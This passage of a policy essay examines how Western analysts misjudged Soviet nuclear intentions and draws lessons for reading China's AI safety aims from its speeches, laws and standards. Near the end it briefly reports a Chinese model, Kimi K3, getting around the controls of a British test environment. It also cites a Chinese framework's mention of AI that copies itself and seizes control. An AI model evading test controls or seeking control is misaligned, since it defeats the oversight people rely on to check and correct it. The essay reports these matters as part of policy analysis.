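Team B did better on other points. Danilevich acknowledged that the Soviet Union had sought superiority "just as the U.S." had, and Tsygichko said that the Soviet Union officially adopted parity only after 1985. According to the witnesses, Soviet planners thought the nuclear balance was inherently unstable and one side would always be pulling ahead, so the only safe position was to be in front. They wanted superiority for security and influence, and did not expect it to win them a war.

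Garthoff had argued that Soviet leaders accepted mutual deterrence and saw it as basically stable. Hines partly disagrees. His witnesses understood that each side could destroy the other, but they never saw their own vulnerability as desirable and kept looking for ways to limit the damage. He notes that on this question Garthoff had relied mainly on published Soviet writing and on conversations with Soviet diplomats while taking part in arms talks. A diplomat's job is to present the government's position to foreigners, and Soviet officers used different words for deterrence than the diplomats did.

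American officials also underrated *preemption*, or striking first in the belief that the other side is about to strike. In the 1960s Soviet crews needed five or six hours to fuel their missiles and another two or three to fit the warheads, so a Soviet reply would have come far too late. Danilevich said Soviet doctrine therefore called for preemption. From 1969 the political leadership moved the armed forces towards launching once an American attack was under way, and it renounced preemption around 1980. The military apparently never gave it up entirely. Schlesinger had considered preemption a remote possibility. Team B was nearer the truth when it wrote that Moscow would be ready to strike first if war looked imminent.

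American confidence that a preemptive Soviet strike was very unlikely could have been as dangerous as American alarm. In a severe crisis, a president with that confidence might have ordered a precautionary alert that Soviet commanders would have mistaken for the start of an attack.

The witnesses said that the Soviet Union never planned to start a nuclear war unprovoked. After the German Defence Ministry obtained East German military records, it reported that Warsaw Pact exercises had included surprise nuclear first strikes. The historian Beatrice Heuser went through the same records and found that the exercises always assumed that NATO was already preparing a nuclear launch. Hines thinks the ministry confused preemption with unprovoked attack, and Heuser's work supports his view without relying on his witnesses' testimony.

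The Soviet Union publicly threatened an all-out reply to any nuclear attack, however small. Hines asked Kataev what the leaders would really have done if the United States had fired three missiles at remote bases in Siberia. Kataev, who had worked closely with those leaders for years, thought for a long time and said, "I just don't know."

### Who ordered the missiles

In Hines's account, the defence industry had more say than the generals over how many weapons the Soviet Union built. Western analysts had generally assumed that the armed forces decided what they needed and the factories supplied it. The ministries that made the weapons grew stronger under Brezhnev, who came from the defence industry and avoided decisions that would offend anyone. At one stage they were developing 12 intercontinental missiles. When the Defence Council met in 1969 to choose between two new missiles, it ordered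 both.

In 1976 Dmitri Ustinov, who had run the arms industry for most of his career, became defence minister. General Makhmut Gareev recalled that the military felt it "had been taken over by the enemy". The industry sometimes delivered weapons that the armed forces had not asked for. Burr and Savranskaya record that when some officials proposed making fewer missiles, industry representatives objected that this would cause unemployment.

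American analysts tried to infer Soviet strategy from the variety and number of Soviet weapons. Hines argues that if many of those weapons were built to keep factories busy, this method made Soviet aims look more aggressive than they were. The BDM study concluded that American analysts generally overestimated Soviet aggressiveness. Judging Beijing's aims in AI from the number of data centres presents the same difficulty, because provinces and companies have their own reasons to build them.

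The General Staff, not the defence industry, had the final say on how the armed forces would use the weapons, and political leaders had their own reasons for wanting superiority. Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment and had sponsored the study, was not satisfied with it. He wrote in September 1995 that Hines had left BDM before finishing the report. He did not say which part he thought incomplete, but Burr and Savranskaya infer that the argument about the defence industry had not convinced him.

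### How far to trust the witnesses

Some of the witnesses misremembered events. Kataev insisted that the threat from the American MX missile dated from the mid-1960s, even after Hines objected that the programme began in the 1970s.

The witnesses also disagreed about whether the Soviet Union had ever deployed the Dead Hand, a system that would have launched missiles automatically if an American strike had killed the leadership. General Varfolomei Korobushin of the missile forces angrily told Hines that it existed and was still working. Viktor Surikov, who said he had helped design it, told Hines that Akhromeev had rejected it on Korobushin's own advice. Danilevich said the Soviets had stopped work on it because it was too dangerous. Hines could not settle the question, even though it was about equipment rather than intentions.

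Some witnesses had motives to slant their accounts. Retired officers would prefer to be remembered as never having meant to attack first, and men who had lost budget disputes with Ustinov might exaggerate his power. Hines's finding about the industry is stronger because industrialists as well as officers told him that the military usually lost. But most of the men who had made the final decisions, including Brezhnev, Grechko and Ustinov, were dead, so Hines had to learn their views from subordinates. He also couldn't check much against the archives, because Russian officials kept nearly all the relevant documents from after 1963 closed.

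He took his surprise at some of the answers as a kind of confirmation, but it is weak confirmation, since an invented answer can be surprising too. The secret journals and lectures are better evidence, and they support him most firmly on military doctrine. Some evidence of what Brezhnev privately believed, such as the story of the trembling hand, comes from only one witness.

### Did Soviet programmes react to American ones?

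Garthoff faults American analysts for rarely considering that Soviet programmes were partly a reaction to American ones. For example, he notes that the Soviet Union added 1,050 long-range missiles and bombers between 1968 and 1972. Team B and others called this buildup unprecedented, but the United States had added 1,060 in the previous five years.

Hines concluded that Soviet nuclear forces responded relatively little to what the United States did, and that if the Americans had cut back, the Soviet Union would probably have carried on. In his account, the number of weapons depended more on the factories, but competition with the United States drove much of the new technology. After the Americans put several warheads on one missile, the Soviet Union hurried to do the same. It also built a space shuttle, against the Defence Ministry's objections, because officials wrongly took the American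 one for a military system.

So the two men disagree less than their general statements suggest. The closest thing to a test came in 1967, when the United States stopped adding missile launchers. The Soviet Union kept building and overtook the United States in intercontinental missiles in 1969. That fits Hines's view, but it shows little about how Moscow would have responded to restraint. The Americans had stopped only because adding warheads to existing missiles would keep them ahead more effectively, and in 1980 they still had about 9,200 warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000.

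Negotiated limits did more than American restraint. In the late 1960s American estimates had allowed for up to 7,000 Soviet missile-defence launchers. A 1972 treaty and its 1974 protocol limited each country to 100. Gregorii Kornienko, a former Soviet deputy foreign minister, gave most of the credit for stopping the Soviet plans to Mstislav Keldysh, a mathematician who headed the Academy of Sciences and whose advice Brezhnev accepted as truth. Western writers on Soviet defence had hardly mentioned Keldysh. His influence suggests why a country that ignored American restraint might still accept a limit on both sides. Keldysh already thought the competition wasteful, and an agreement helped him win the argument.

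### A treaty broken in secret

The Soviet Union did not keep every agreement. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, and it was one of the three governments that formally looked after the treaty. Within about two years its leaders had set up Biopreparat, which continued a secret weapons programme under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical business. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

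In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory and said so publicly in 1980. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some respected American scientists found that explanation plausible. From 1984 the Reagan administration formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention. Critics had reason to be sceptical, because the administration had also accused Moscow of supplying poisons known as "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, and independent scientists identified many of the supposed samples as bee droppings.

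The accusation about the convention was correct, but American and British agencies had underestimated the programme. They learned its scale after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the work had continued after the treaty, and investigators who visited Sverdlovsk found that most victims had been downwind of the military site. Kataev's papers later helped historians reconstruct how officials prepared misleading answers to Western questions about the programme.

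The Soviet Union's signature on the Biological Weapons Convention and its years of public support for the ban were very weak evidence of what it was doing. The convention had no inspections, and outsiders could not tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory from above. Missile launchers were easier to count from space. The Soviet Union also broke the missile defence treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, but American satellites found the radar in 1983 and the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation in 1989. An agreement on AI would raise the same difficulty as the biological weapons ban, since satellites can show a data centre but not what its operators are training there.

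Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. This does not excuse the Soviet breach, but it makes the motive harder to judge. The United States had in fact given up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and Alibek changed his mind only after visiting American sites in 1991.

### The war scare of 1983

In December 1980 the heads of American military intelligence wrote that Soviet leaders were "confident that the strategic military balance has shifted in the Kremlin's favor". Five months later the Soviet leadership ordered its intelligence services to watch for signs of a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and NATO. The operation was called RYAN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. Officers abroad had to report signs such as lights burning late in defence ministries and unusual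 blood drives. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, said that his colleagues sent alarming reports they did not believe because Moscow had asked for them.

Garthoff puts the peak of the alarm in late 1983. That March, President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced research into missile defence. In September, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. In November, shortly before the first new American missiles reached West Germany, NATO staffs practised the procedure for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

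In May 1984, American agencies judged that Soviet leaders had not seen any real danger of imminent war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members had once pressed for Team B, reviewed the episode in 1990 and faulted that judgment. It thought the United States might have unknowingly put relations with Moscow on a hair trigger. Historians still disagree about how great the danger was, and some who have worked in Soviet and East European archives find little sign that the top leaders expected an attack that week.

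The evidence for a broader Soviet fear of American attack is stronger than the evidence for a panic over Able Archer. Hines's witnesses described the fear independently of the exercise, and no secret source is needed to trace it to the German surprise attack of June 1941. Soviet leaders had been saying in public for years that the United States was preparing for war. Many Americans took this for propaganda, which it was, but many of the people who issued it also believed it. They were wrong about American intentions, which made the belief more dangerous. Chinese officials who say that American AI policy aims to hold their country down may be equally sincere, whether or not they are right.

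### Gorbachev's new doctrine

The West made its last large error when Soviet intentions changed. In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders publicly renounced the idea of victory in a general nuclear war. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, endorsed that position, and the Communist Party wrote it into its 1986 programme. In May 1987 the Warsaw Pact announced a defensive military doctrine. That November, the American intelligence agencies wrote in a joint estimate that Gorbachev's new thinking on security had "a substantial propaganda component". They expected even the most radical reformers to reject an inferior military position.

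Garthoff points to evidence that the new doctrine was more than propaganda. In January 1988 the lead editorial in *Military Thought*, then still confidential, told officers to treat it as practical guidance, and that year's exercises gave much more attention to defence. Soviet officers also argued fiercely over the change, and they would have had little reason to if it had been only a show for foreigners.

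On 1 December 1988 US intelligence agencies reported "no convincing evidence" of basic change in how the Soviet Union would fight a nuclear war. Six days later Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 men without asking for anything in return. He would also withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, which would remove much of the Warsaw Pact's ability to attack the West. In June the CIA's own Soviet analysts had seen "a good chance" of unilateral cuts by the end of the decade, after comparing the published Soviet debates with secret sources and finding that the two matched.

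## Why do trained analysts misread a rival?

The American analysts who saw "no convincing evidence" of change in December 1988 had access to secret sources, and some had studied the Soviet armed forces for their whole careers. Psychologists and political scientists have offered several explanations of how such people go wrong. Most of these are not specific to the Soviet Union, so they apply equally to people who read Chinese documents.

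### Expectations and first impressions

People tend to see what they expect to see, especially when the evidence is ambiguous and they are confident of their theory. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1968) illustrated this with an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, including some impossible ones, such as a red spade or a black diamond. People took longer to recognise the trick cards, and at first sometimes mistook them for ordinary ones. After correctly identifying one trick card, they spotted others much faster. But people who had found a little support for a wrong answer often stuck to it, until it seemed that "nothing could change the subject's report".

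American analysts were used to Soviet leaders who built up their forces or offered cuts as propaganda. A leader who gave up 500,000 soldiers and asked for nothing in return fit neither pattern.

Jervis thinks it can be reasonable to hold on to a theory when some evidence contradicts it. A scientist who dropped a good theory at every odd reading would get nowhere, although explaining odd readings away sometimes means missing a discovery. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved, assumed he had made a mistake, and so failed to discover Neptune. People who study a rival have another reason for caution, because an odd reading may be a deliberate deception. Jervis also points out that Churchill, who was right about Hitler, fitted each new report to what he already believed, just as Chamberlain did.

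Early guesses also last longer than they should. Richards Heuer collected the psychological research on this for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, and the agency republished his articles as *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). In the chapter *Perception*, he describes an experiment in which people looked at a blurred picture that slowly came into focus. Those who started with a very blurred picture needed a sharper image to recognise it than those who started with a less blurred one, because their early guesses got in the way.

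An analyst who follows a problem from the beginning, when reports are few and unclear, may form a wrong first impression and keep it as the evidence improves, much as people who first see a very blurred picture are slower to recognize it as it comes into focus. A newcomer who sees only the later evidence may do better. Jervis argues that contradictory evidence has the least effect when it arrives in small pieces, because each piece is easy to explain away. Specialists on Chinese AI policy get most of their evidence this way, one speech or draft regulation at a time.

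### More information and more confidence

Agencies often respond to a failure by collecting more information. Heuer questioned this in *Do You Really Need More Information?*, another chapter of his book. His main example was a horse-racing study that the psychologist Paul Slovic (1973) had described in a talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*.

Slovic recruited eight expert handicappers, people who predict horse races from published records. He gave them a list of 88 variables from those records, such as the weight a horse would carry, how well its jockey had done and how long ago it had last run. Each handicapper chose the 5 variables he would most want to know, then the 10, 20 and 40. For each of 40 real races, with the names removed, the handicapper predicted the first five horses in order, using 5 variables, then 10, 20 and 40, and stated his confidence each time.

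With five items of information, the handicappers picked the winner 17% of the time and thought they had picked it 19% of the time. Collins, in *Additional information*, notes that each race had ten horses, so guessing would have been right 10% of the time. The handicappers' accuracy was still 17% with ten items and with forty, but their confidence rose to 24% and then to above 30%.

Individually, three of the eight handicappers became less accurate, two improved and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident. The blogger Big Al (2020) reprinted the relevant part of the talk in *Study of Horse Handicappers*, including a finding that Heuer left out. When the handicappers judged the same races a second time, their rankings changed more if they had more information.

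Eight people are a small sample, and Slovic was describing research still under way. But other researchers have found the same pattern. Stuart Oskamp gave 32 psychologists a case file in four instalments and asked them 25 questions about the patient's personality after each one. Their confidence rose strongly, but their accuracy hardly improved. In *The illusion of knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov asked people to predict basketball games from statistics and also told half of them the teams' names. Knowing the names made people more confident and less accurate.

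Trained analysts may misread a rival partly because they use less of their information than they believe. Researchers asked stock market analysts to predict how 50 shares would perform and then to say how much weight they had given each fact. A statistical model of the predictions described the analysts' reasoning better than their own explanations did. Heuer concludes from several such studies that experts rely on a few main variables and overestimate the influence of the rest. The additional facts make a conclusion feel better supported but don't change it.

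Some information does improve accuracy. Analysts broadly agree on what makes an army division ready to fight, so better data about its men and equipment helps them judge its readiness. They have no agreed model of how a foreign leader makes decisions, so Heuer thinks their conclusions about one depend at least as much on their own models as on the data. The tail numbers on the Bison bombers helped the CIA because its production estimate depended directly on the size of each batch. Team B would not have learned whether Brezhnev believed Soviet doctrine by reading thousands more pages of it.

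Information had the opposite effect on Hines, whose interviews with Soviet officials later tested the American estimates. As he learned Russian and studied Soviet military thought, he became less sure that he could predict Soviet leaders. When he began work in Washington in the 1980s, he was surprised how few of his colleagues shared his doubts. Heuer allows for such cases, because contradictory information can lower an analyst's confidence.

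### Mirror imaging

People get many of their ideas about foreign leaders from their own working lives. Joseph Kennedy, the American ambassador in London before the Second World War, had run two federal commissions concerned with business. According to a study that Jervis cites, he attributed German aggression mainly to an unsound economy. Some historians similarly argue that Chamberlain, a businessman, could not believe that Hitler was fundamentally different from himself. Jervis notes the objection that many prominent British politicians of the time do not fit this pattern.

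An experiment gives firmer evidence than these biographies. DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon gave executives from sales, accounting, production and other departments the same information about a company and asked what would be best for the company as a whole. The executives' answers largely reflected the concerns of their own departments.

Mirror imaging can make a rival look threatening as well as harmless. Team B accused the CIA of it for supposing that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. Hines argues that analysts on Team B's side were the worst offenders. Many of them wanted the United States to prepare to fight and survive a nuclear war, but saying so openly would have alarmed American voters and helped Soviet propaganda. Hines thinks they argued about Soviet strategy instead, and attributed to Moscow the strategy they wanted for Washington. He remembers senior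 intelligence officers explaining that the Soviets "had more hair on their chests" than American leaders.

A senior strategist who had worked on the estimates partly confirmed this. He told Hines that he and others were frustrated with American officials who thought only about deterrence, and that this frustration had made them more eager to portray the Soviets as ready to fight. This is one unnamed man's recollection, reported by someone who had argued against his side, but he was admitting something against his own interest.

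An American who believes that the first country to build AGI will dominate the world can make the same mistake about China. He may assume that Xi Jinping believes this too, and then read every new data centre as part of a race to build AGI first.

### A rival with one mind

Jervis thinks governments generally see a rival as more centralised and disciplined than it is. Outsiders see the resulting policy but very little of the quarrelling, bargaining and disobedience behind it. So they look for a single purpose that would explain everything the rival does, even though they know no such purpose would explain their own government's policies. People can make the same mistake about domestic rivals. One study of the US House of Representatives found that Democrats and Republicans each thought the other party was more united than their own.

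Governments also learn much of what they know about a rival from its diplomats, and may mistake the diplomats' views for those of the whole government. In 1918 the Allies wrongly thought that Japan was ready to send troops to Siberia without American consent. Their ambassadors had talked mostly to the foreign minister, one of the few Japanese leaders who favoured doing so.

Hines found a clear case of a divided leadership in Moscow. In 1969 the Defence Council decided to invest in missiles that could survive an American attack, so that the Soviet Union would not need to strike first. Defence minister Grechko signed the decision but disagreed with it, and he delayed the work for years while the Soviet Union accumulated large numbers of vulnerable missiles. American analysts therefore saw evidence of two contradictory strategies. Those who assumed a united leadership accepted the evidence that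 fitted their view and dismissed the rest as deception or idle speculation.

American analysts had some reason to be suspicious of Soviet debates, since propagandists did sometimes stage them for foreigners. But when the Soviet Union finally deployed protected missiles, and in the large numbers that Grechko and the arms industry had wanted, many Americans mistook the combination for a single plan, developed over many years, to fight a nuclear war.

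### Influence and hostility

Jervis also noticed that when a rival does what governments want, they tend to think they caused it. When the rival does something harmful, they blame its motives and overlook what they did to provoke it. Jervis's example of the first error comes from the early months of Bolshevik rule, when American representatives in Russia protested against several of the new government's actions. The Bolsheviks changed their position, and the Americans believed their protests were largely responsible.

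Both errors are easy to make about AI. If Beijing tightened its rules after American pressure, officials in Washington would be tempted to take the credit. If it built faster after losing access to American chips, they might attribute that to Chinese ambition alone.

Jervis argues that governments more often see hostility that is not there than miss hostility that is. People who do not see themselves as threatening find it hard to believe that others fear them, and some officials regard suspicion as their duty. Training may strengthen this tendency. Hans Toch and Richard Schulte showed ambiguous pictures to police students, and the advanced students saw more violence in them than the beginners did, though nobody can say which group saw the pictures correctly. Jervis suspects that professional diplomats have a similar tendency, rarely mistaking an aggressor for a peaceful state but often making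 the opposite mistake.

He based the claim on his impression of diplomatic history and did not count cases. Even if he is right, a government might reasonably choose not to correct for the bias, for the same reason American analysts gave for making worst-case estimates.

### Keeping score of experts

Experts seldom find out how often they are wrong. Heuer observed that analysts get little systematic feedback, and that even when a forecast comes true, they usually cannot tell whether it did so for the reasons they gave. The psychologist Philip Tetlock decided to track how accurate experts' forecasts were. He got the idea in 1984, while serving on a National Research Council committee on American-Soviet relations. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), he was struck by how many of the eminent specialists flatly contradicted one another and ignored counterarguments.

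Over almost 20 years, Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts who had an average of more than 12 years' experience. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength at the next election, keeping its position or gaining, and the experts divided ten points among them according to how likely they thought each one was (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). The Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk by Tetlock (2007) put the total at 28,000 forecasts. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gave more than 82,000, probably because it counted all three probabilities for each question.

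The experts forecast badly, but other people did worse, and simple statistical rules did better than either. Journalists often summarise this as proof that experts are useless, which Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, thinks leaves out half of the result.

How the experts thought affected their accuracy more than their politics did. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. *Hedgehogs* explain events with one big idea, while *foxes* draw on many and change their minds more readily. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the forecasts of the best foxes explained 20% of the variation in what happened, and those of the worst hedgehogs less than 7%. Foxes forecast better in their own fields than outside them, but hedgehogs forecast worse in theirs. A hedgehog may find more ways to defend his big idea in a subject he knows well, as the handicappers found more reasons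 for confidence. Extreme political views hardly affected the accuracy of foxes but made a large difference among hedgehogs.

Even the best foxes left four-fifths of the variation unexplained. Tetlock also noticed that experts rarely gave up a theory when it failed. They said they would be proved right later, or that "the evilness of the enemy is still the main event here".

### What agencies reward

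Colleagues ought to be able to correct an analyst's psychological errors. Hines's chapter on American errors, which draws on about nine years of his own government experience, suggests why they often did not. By his account, a large group of analysts in the 1980s saw Soviet leaders as reckless and a smaller group saw them as defensive, though much of the evidence was deeply ambiguous. Both groups attacked people who pointed out this ambiguity even more fiercely than they attacked each other. Hines concluded that uncertainty "was more threatening than certainty, even in an opposing view".

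Many in Washington thought the Soviet army would use nuclear weapons almost casually. Hines thought it was preparing to win a war in Europe without them, and to make his point he exaggerated how ready it was to attack. He later discovered that other people were using his analysis to argue that Soviet generals were warmongers, which he did not believe.

Analysts also adapted their judgments to what they thought their superiors wanted, usually without noticing. In the first Reagan administration, Defence Department analysts expected senior officials not to welcome reports that Soviet motives were complicated. They wrote some anyway, but few reached the White House.

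Some of the interference was deliberate. Hines and his colleagues briefed NATO's senior commanders over four months, for hours at a time, on how the Soviet army might fight without nuclear weapons. General Bernard Rogers, the supreme commander in Europe, was alarmed and recommended the briefing to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Intelligence managers in Washington, who disagreed with Hines, had him cut it to 12 minutes and told him to answer questions with a yes or no if he could. The chairman said afterwards that he did not understand why Rogers was so excited. This account comes from Hines, who lost the dispute, but he gives enough names and detail for others to check it.

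Hines also blames poor scholarship. In the early 1980s analysts quoted Soviet statements from the 1950s and 1960s as current doctrine, without asking whether anything had changed. The Soviet shift to launching under attack was agreed in 1969, but it became technically possible only in 1979 and apparently did not enter formal plans until at least 1981. Anyone who quotes a Chinese AI plan from 2017 as evidence of what Beijing wants now should first check whether its aims have changed since.

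### Why some failures are unavoidable

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that no reform would end intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, officials have little time, and every remedy for one kind of error makes another more likely. An agency that always reports the worst case will raise false alarms until its readers ignore them. When an official devil's advocate is appointed to dispute the prevailing view, his colleagues soon start politely ignoring him.

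Israel's experience in 1973 shows how a false alarm can do harm. Israel called up reserves in the spring because it feared an Egyptian attack, but none came. When Egyptian troops massed again in October, Israeli leaders put off a full mobilisation until the day of the attack.

Jervis reached a similar conclusion with a comparison to eyesight. To someone using one eye, a nearby golf ball, a baseball further away and a basketball further still can look exactly the same, and nobody would call him biased for guessing wrong. Evidence about intentions is usually just as ambiguous, and the view that turns out to be mistaken may even have had more evidence behind it at the time.

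This defence excuses wrong guesses better than false certainty. Hines agrees that analysts could not have known some important things, such as how far the arms industry had come to dominate the generals or how early Brezhnev had become unfit to rule. But in most of the cases he examined, the secret evidence was good enough to justify at least admitting doubt, which the analysts did not do.

Betts and Hines also disagree about who was most to blame. Betts thought the worst mistakes usually came from the officials who received the intelligence. Hines found that defence secretaries such as Brown and Schlesinger understood Soviet aims better than the specialists did, because they looked at the data themselves and ignored much of the analysis. Betts was thinking largely of surprise attacks, when leaders have days or hours to decide. Brown and Schlesinger had years, and nothing forced them to choose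 one interpretation. Governments deciding what to do about Chinese AI also have some time, though less than they would like if capabilities keep improving at the present rate.

### Is the Soviet comparison itself a bias?

Critics of the American debate on China often object to any comparison with the Soviet Union. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in 2024 that China might use advanced AI to dominate the world. In *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*, a contributor to a forum popular with AI safety researchers suspected that this view came from "crudely analogising the CCP to the USSR". The critic admitted that they were not an expert and had read only summaries of Aschenbrenner's argument. But one person who replied had lived in China for a decade and said they had lost count of how often people had confidently described the country inaccurately.

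Jervis's research supports the objection. He found that leaders often draw on a historical analogy before studying the case at hand. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman immediately thought of Japan's invasion of Manchuria. Jervis expected decision-makers to draw analogies most readily from events that were recent, had large consequences and involved them personally. He also expected an analogy to influence people more if they knew few others. For many senior Americans, the Cold War meets all these conditions.

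He also pointed out that Hitler's career made people quicker to see later rulers as aggressors, but did not make those rulers more likely to be aggressors. By the same reasoning, the Soviet breach of the biological weapons ban does not show that China would cheat on an AI agreement. Judging whether it would requires evidence about China, including its record on other treaties.

The best answer to the objection is that a comparison can be about the observers instead of the countries they observe. The Soviet record is useful here mainly as evidence about Western analysts, who are still trying to judge a closed leadership from limited sources, often in the same agencies and for superiors who have views of their own. Hines had this use in mind when he hoped that errors on both sides of the Cold War would improve the study of other international confrontations. Most of the causes of error he and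 Jervis describe also appear where no communist government is involved, among racing handicappers, company executives and members of Congress. In the Soviet case, unlike these others, former officials later explained what they had really been thinking. Whether Beijing's institutions resemble Moscow's is a separate question that has to be answered from Chinese sources.

Even this limited use of the record can mislead. A reader who learns that American estimates usually exaggerated the Soviet threat might discount every alarming report about China. Jervis warned that "those who remember the past are condemned to make the opposite mistakes". American agencies began to underestimate Soviet missile forces within three years of the end of the missile gap.

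## Which sources show outsiders what China intends on AI safety?

Beijing's institutions do resemble Moscow's in their propaganda and secrecy, which matters to anyone reading Chinese documents. Hart argues in *Soviet Lessons for China Watching*, an essay for the Washington think tank CSIS, that the Chinese Communist Party took its machinery of government from the Soviet Union between the early 1920s and the 1950s and has kept most of it. That includes propaganda departments at every level and a general rule of secrecy. The Party does not think it owes its citizens or foreigners an account of its plans, and its propaganda officials have no duty to be truthful or consistent. Hart calls the system "opaque by design" and notes that even routine statements can baffle Party members.

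He also accepts that China is more open today than the Soviet Union was for most of its history. In AI the difference is large. The CIA had to estimate Soviet bomber production from tail numbers in a few photographs. Chinese companies publish papers on their AI models and let anyone download many of the models, so foreigners can test them directly. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Large companies such as Alibaba and Baidu also report to foreign investors, and Chinese scientists discuss the dangers of AI in public.

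Most of this openness concerns products. Papers and models are good evidence of capability and of how carefully a company trained a model, but they reveal almost nothing about what Xi Jinping would accept in a treaty. The Politburo publishes no transcripts, and when ministries disagree, outsiders usually see only the final document. An analyst with access to thousands of Chinese papers may know little more about the leadership's intentions than a Kremlinologist knew about the Soviet leadership's.

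### What foreigners can no longer read

China has become less open to outsiders. Hart writes that Beijing has sharply tightened its restrictions on data in recent years, that foreign businesses and academics have lost access to information, and that far fewer Western journalists now work in China. In the spring of 2023 CNKI, the main Chinese database of academic writing, cut foreign universities off from dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Around the same time Wind, a financial data company, stopped giving some foreign clients details from company registries. American researchers had used similar records, the Chinese army's purchasing notices, to find out which AI systems the army was buying.

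Speeches and policy frameworks stay online, often with an official English translation, while the contracts, theses and statistics that might show whether anyone acts on them are becoming harder to get. Analysts who have only the official texts will tend to see the government as more united than it is. Garthoff had the same problem when he judged Soviet views of deterrence mainly from public sources.

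The restrictions are also poor evidence of what Beijing is hiding. An official who closes a database may be protecting a weapons programme, or he may be applying a broad secrecy rule cautiously to stay out of trouble.

### A ranking by authority

The ranking below puts first the sources that commit the people who can give orders, though these sources tend to be less detailed. A speech by Xi binds every official in China but may contain one sentence on AI. A professor can lecture for an hour on loss of control, but he speaks only for himself.

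| Source | Whom it commits | Best evidence of | Poor evidence of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xi's speeches, central Party decisions | The whole party-state | Which subjects officials must take up | Which aim wins when two conflict |
| Laws and binding rules | Ministries and companies | What the state will enforce | Fears it has not yet legislated on |
| Standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework | Nobody directly, though regulators may use them | How regulators' experts think, and which rules may follow | Whether the leaders agree |
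| Ministry plans and statements | One ministry | That ministry's aims | How disputes between ministries end |
| State-linked institutes and networks | Their own members | Which experts have official backing | What the government would sign |
| Company conduct | One company | How firms behave under present incentives | How they would behave under other rules |
| Scientists' statements | The speaker | Which worries are acceptable in public | How many officials share them |
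| Press and WeChat accounts | Nobody | What interested readers are hearing | Policy |

The best source depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether Chinese laboratories test their models should start with the laboratories, however low they rank in the table.

### Leaders and laws

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, the meeting at which it sets economic and social policy for the next five years. Its decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces how officials then interpreted this goal. The decision listed it alongside pandemics and cybersecurity but didn't specify which risks the system was for. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". The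 first call for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large models controllable came later, in a newspaper article by a senior official from Jiangsu province. Of the three texts, this article was the closest to Western worries about AI, but it had the least authority.

Xi has since become more specific. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that China should set up technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 he said that AI should "always remain under human control". SCSP (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, asks whose control he means. SCSP is an American think tank concerned with technological competition, but its question is worth taking seriously because, according to Hart, the Party has long used words such as "democratic" in its own senses. The ambiguity may matter less than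 it seems for loss of control, because the Party could not stop an AI system that no human could stop.

Reports of what Xi says in private are weaker evidence than his published words. Before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. SCSP records that the two governments then agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents, but neither agreed to slow down. China may well hold the view Trump attributed to it, but he was opposing a slowdown at home, and the claim supported his argument.

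Laws require more commitment than speeches, because officials have to enforce them and companies have to comply. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) review China's rules and conclude that they mainly target harmful content and security breaches rather than catastrophes. Since August 2023, companies have had to register public-facing generative models that could influence opinion and pass a security assessment before release. They must show, among other things, that a model upholds "core socialist values". A recommended national standard of April 2025 lists 31 kinds of risk to check for, from forbidden content to discrimination and unreliable service. In October 2025 legislators added AI risk monitoring to the Cybersecurity Law.

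The focus on content in China's AI rules shows what the Party has been willing to enforce so far, but it doesn't prove that Beijing worries only about censorship. Officials already knew how to regulate content, whereas no country has a settled method for measuring whether a model might escape control. The rules also let the state hold up a model before release, a power it would need to slow AI development. Zhang and colleagues think regulators could extend the existing assessments to catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't establish whether regulators want to.

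### Three versions of one framework

Outsiders can see how official wording on loss of control changes from year to year by comparing versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has issued a new version every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Party's internet regulator.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) lists loss of control last among its risks, in the ethics category, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. It includes one sentence on the risk, about AI that might gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The heading places the danger "in the future".

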